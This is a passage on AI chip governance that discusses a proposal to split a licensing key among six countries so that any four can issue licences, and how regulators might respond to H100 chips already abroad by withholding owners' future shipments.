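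A failure of the licensing system could also stop compliant chips everywhere. Foster proposes dividing the licensing key among six countries so that any four could issue a license. No single government could then shut down another country's chips, but any three could block every renewal by refusing to take part. Foster considers some of this leverage useful, because governments would have to negotiate the conditions for running advanced chips.

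For the H100s already abroad, an inquiry is the realistic response. Their owners would have little reason to install firmware that could stop the chips from working, and the signed reports are not yet reliable enough to justify an automatic shutdown. Regulators can put pressure on an owner by withholding its next shipment until it accounts for the missing chips. This would seriously threaten a growing cloud company, but not a shell company that never planned to order again.
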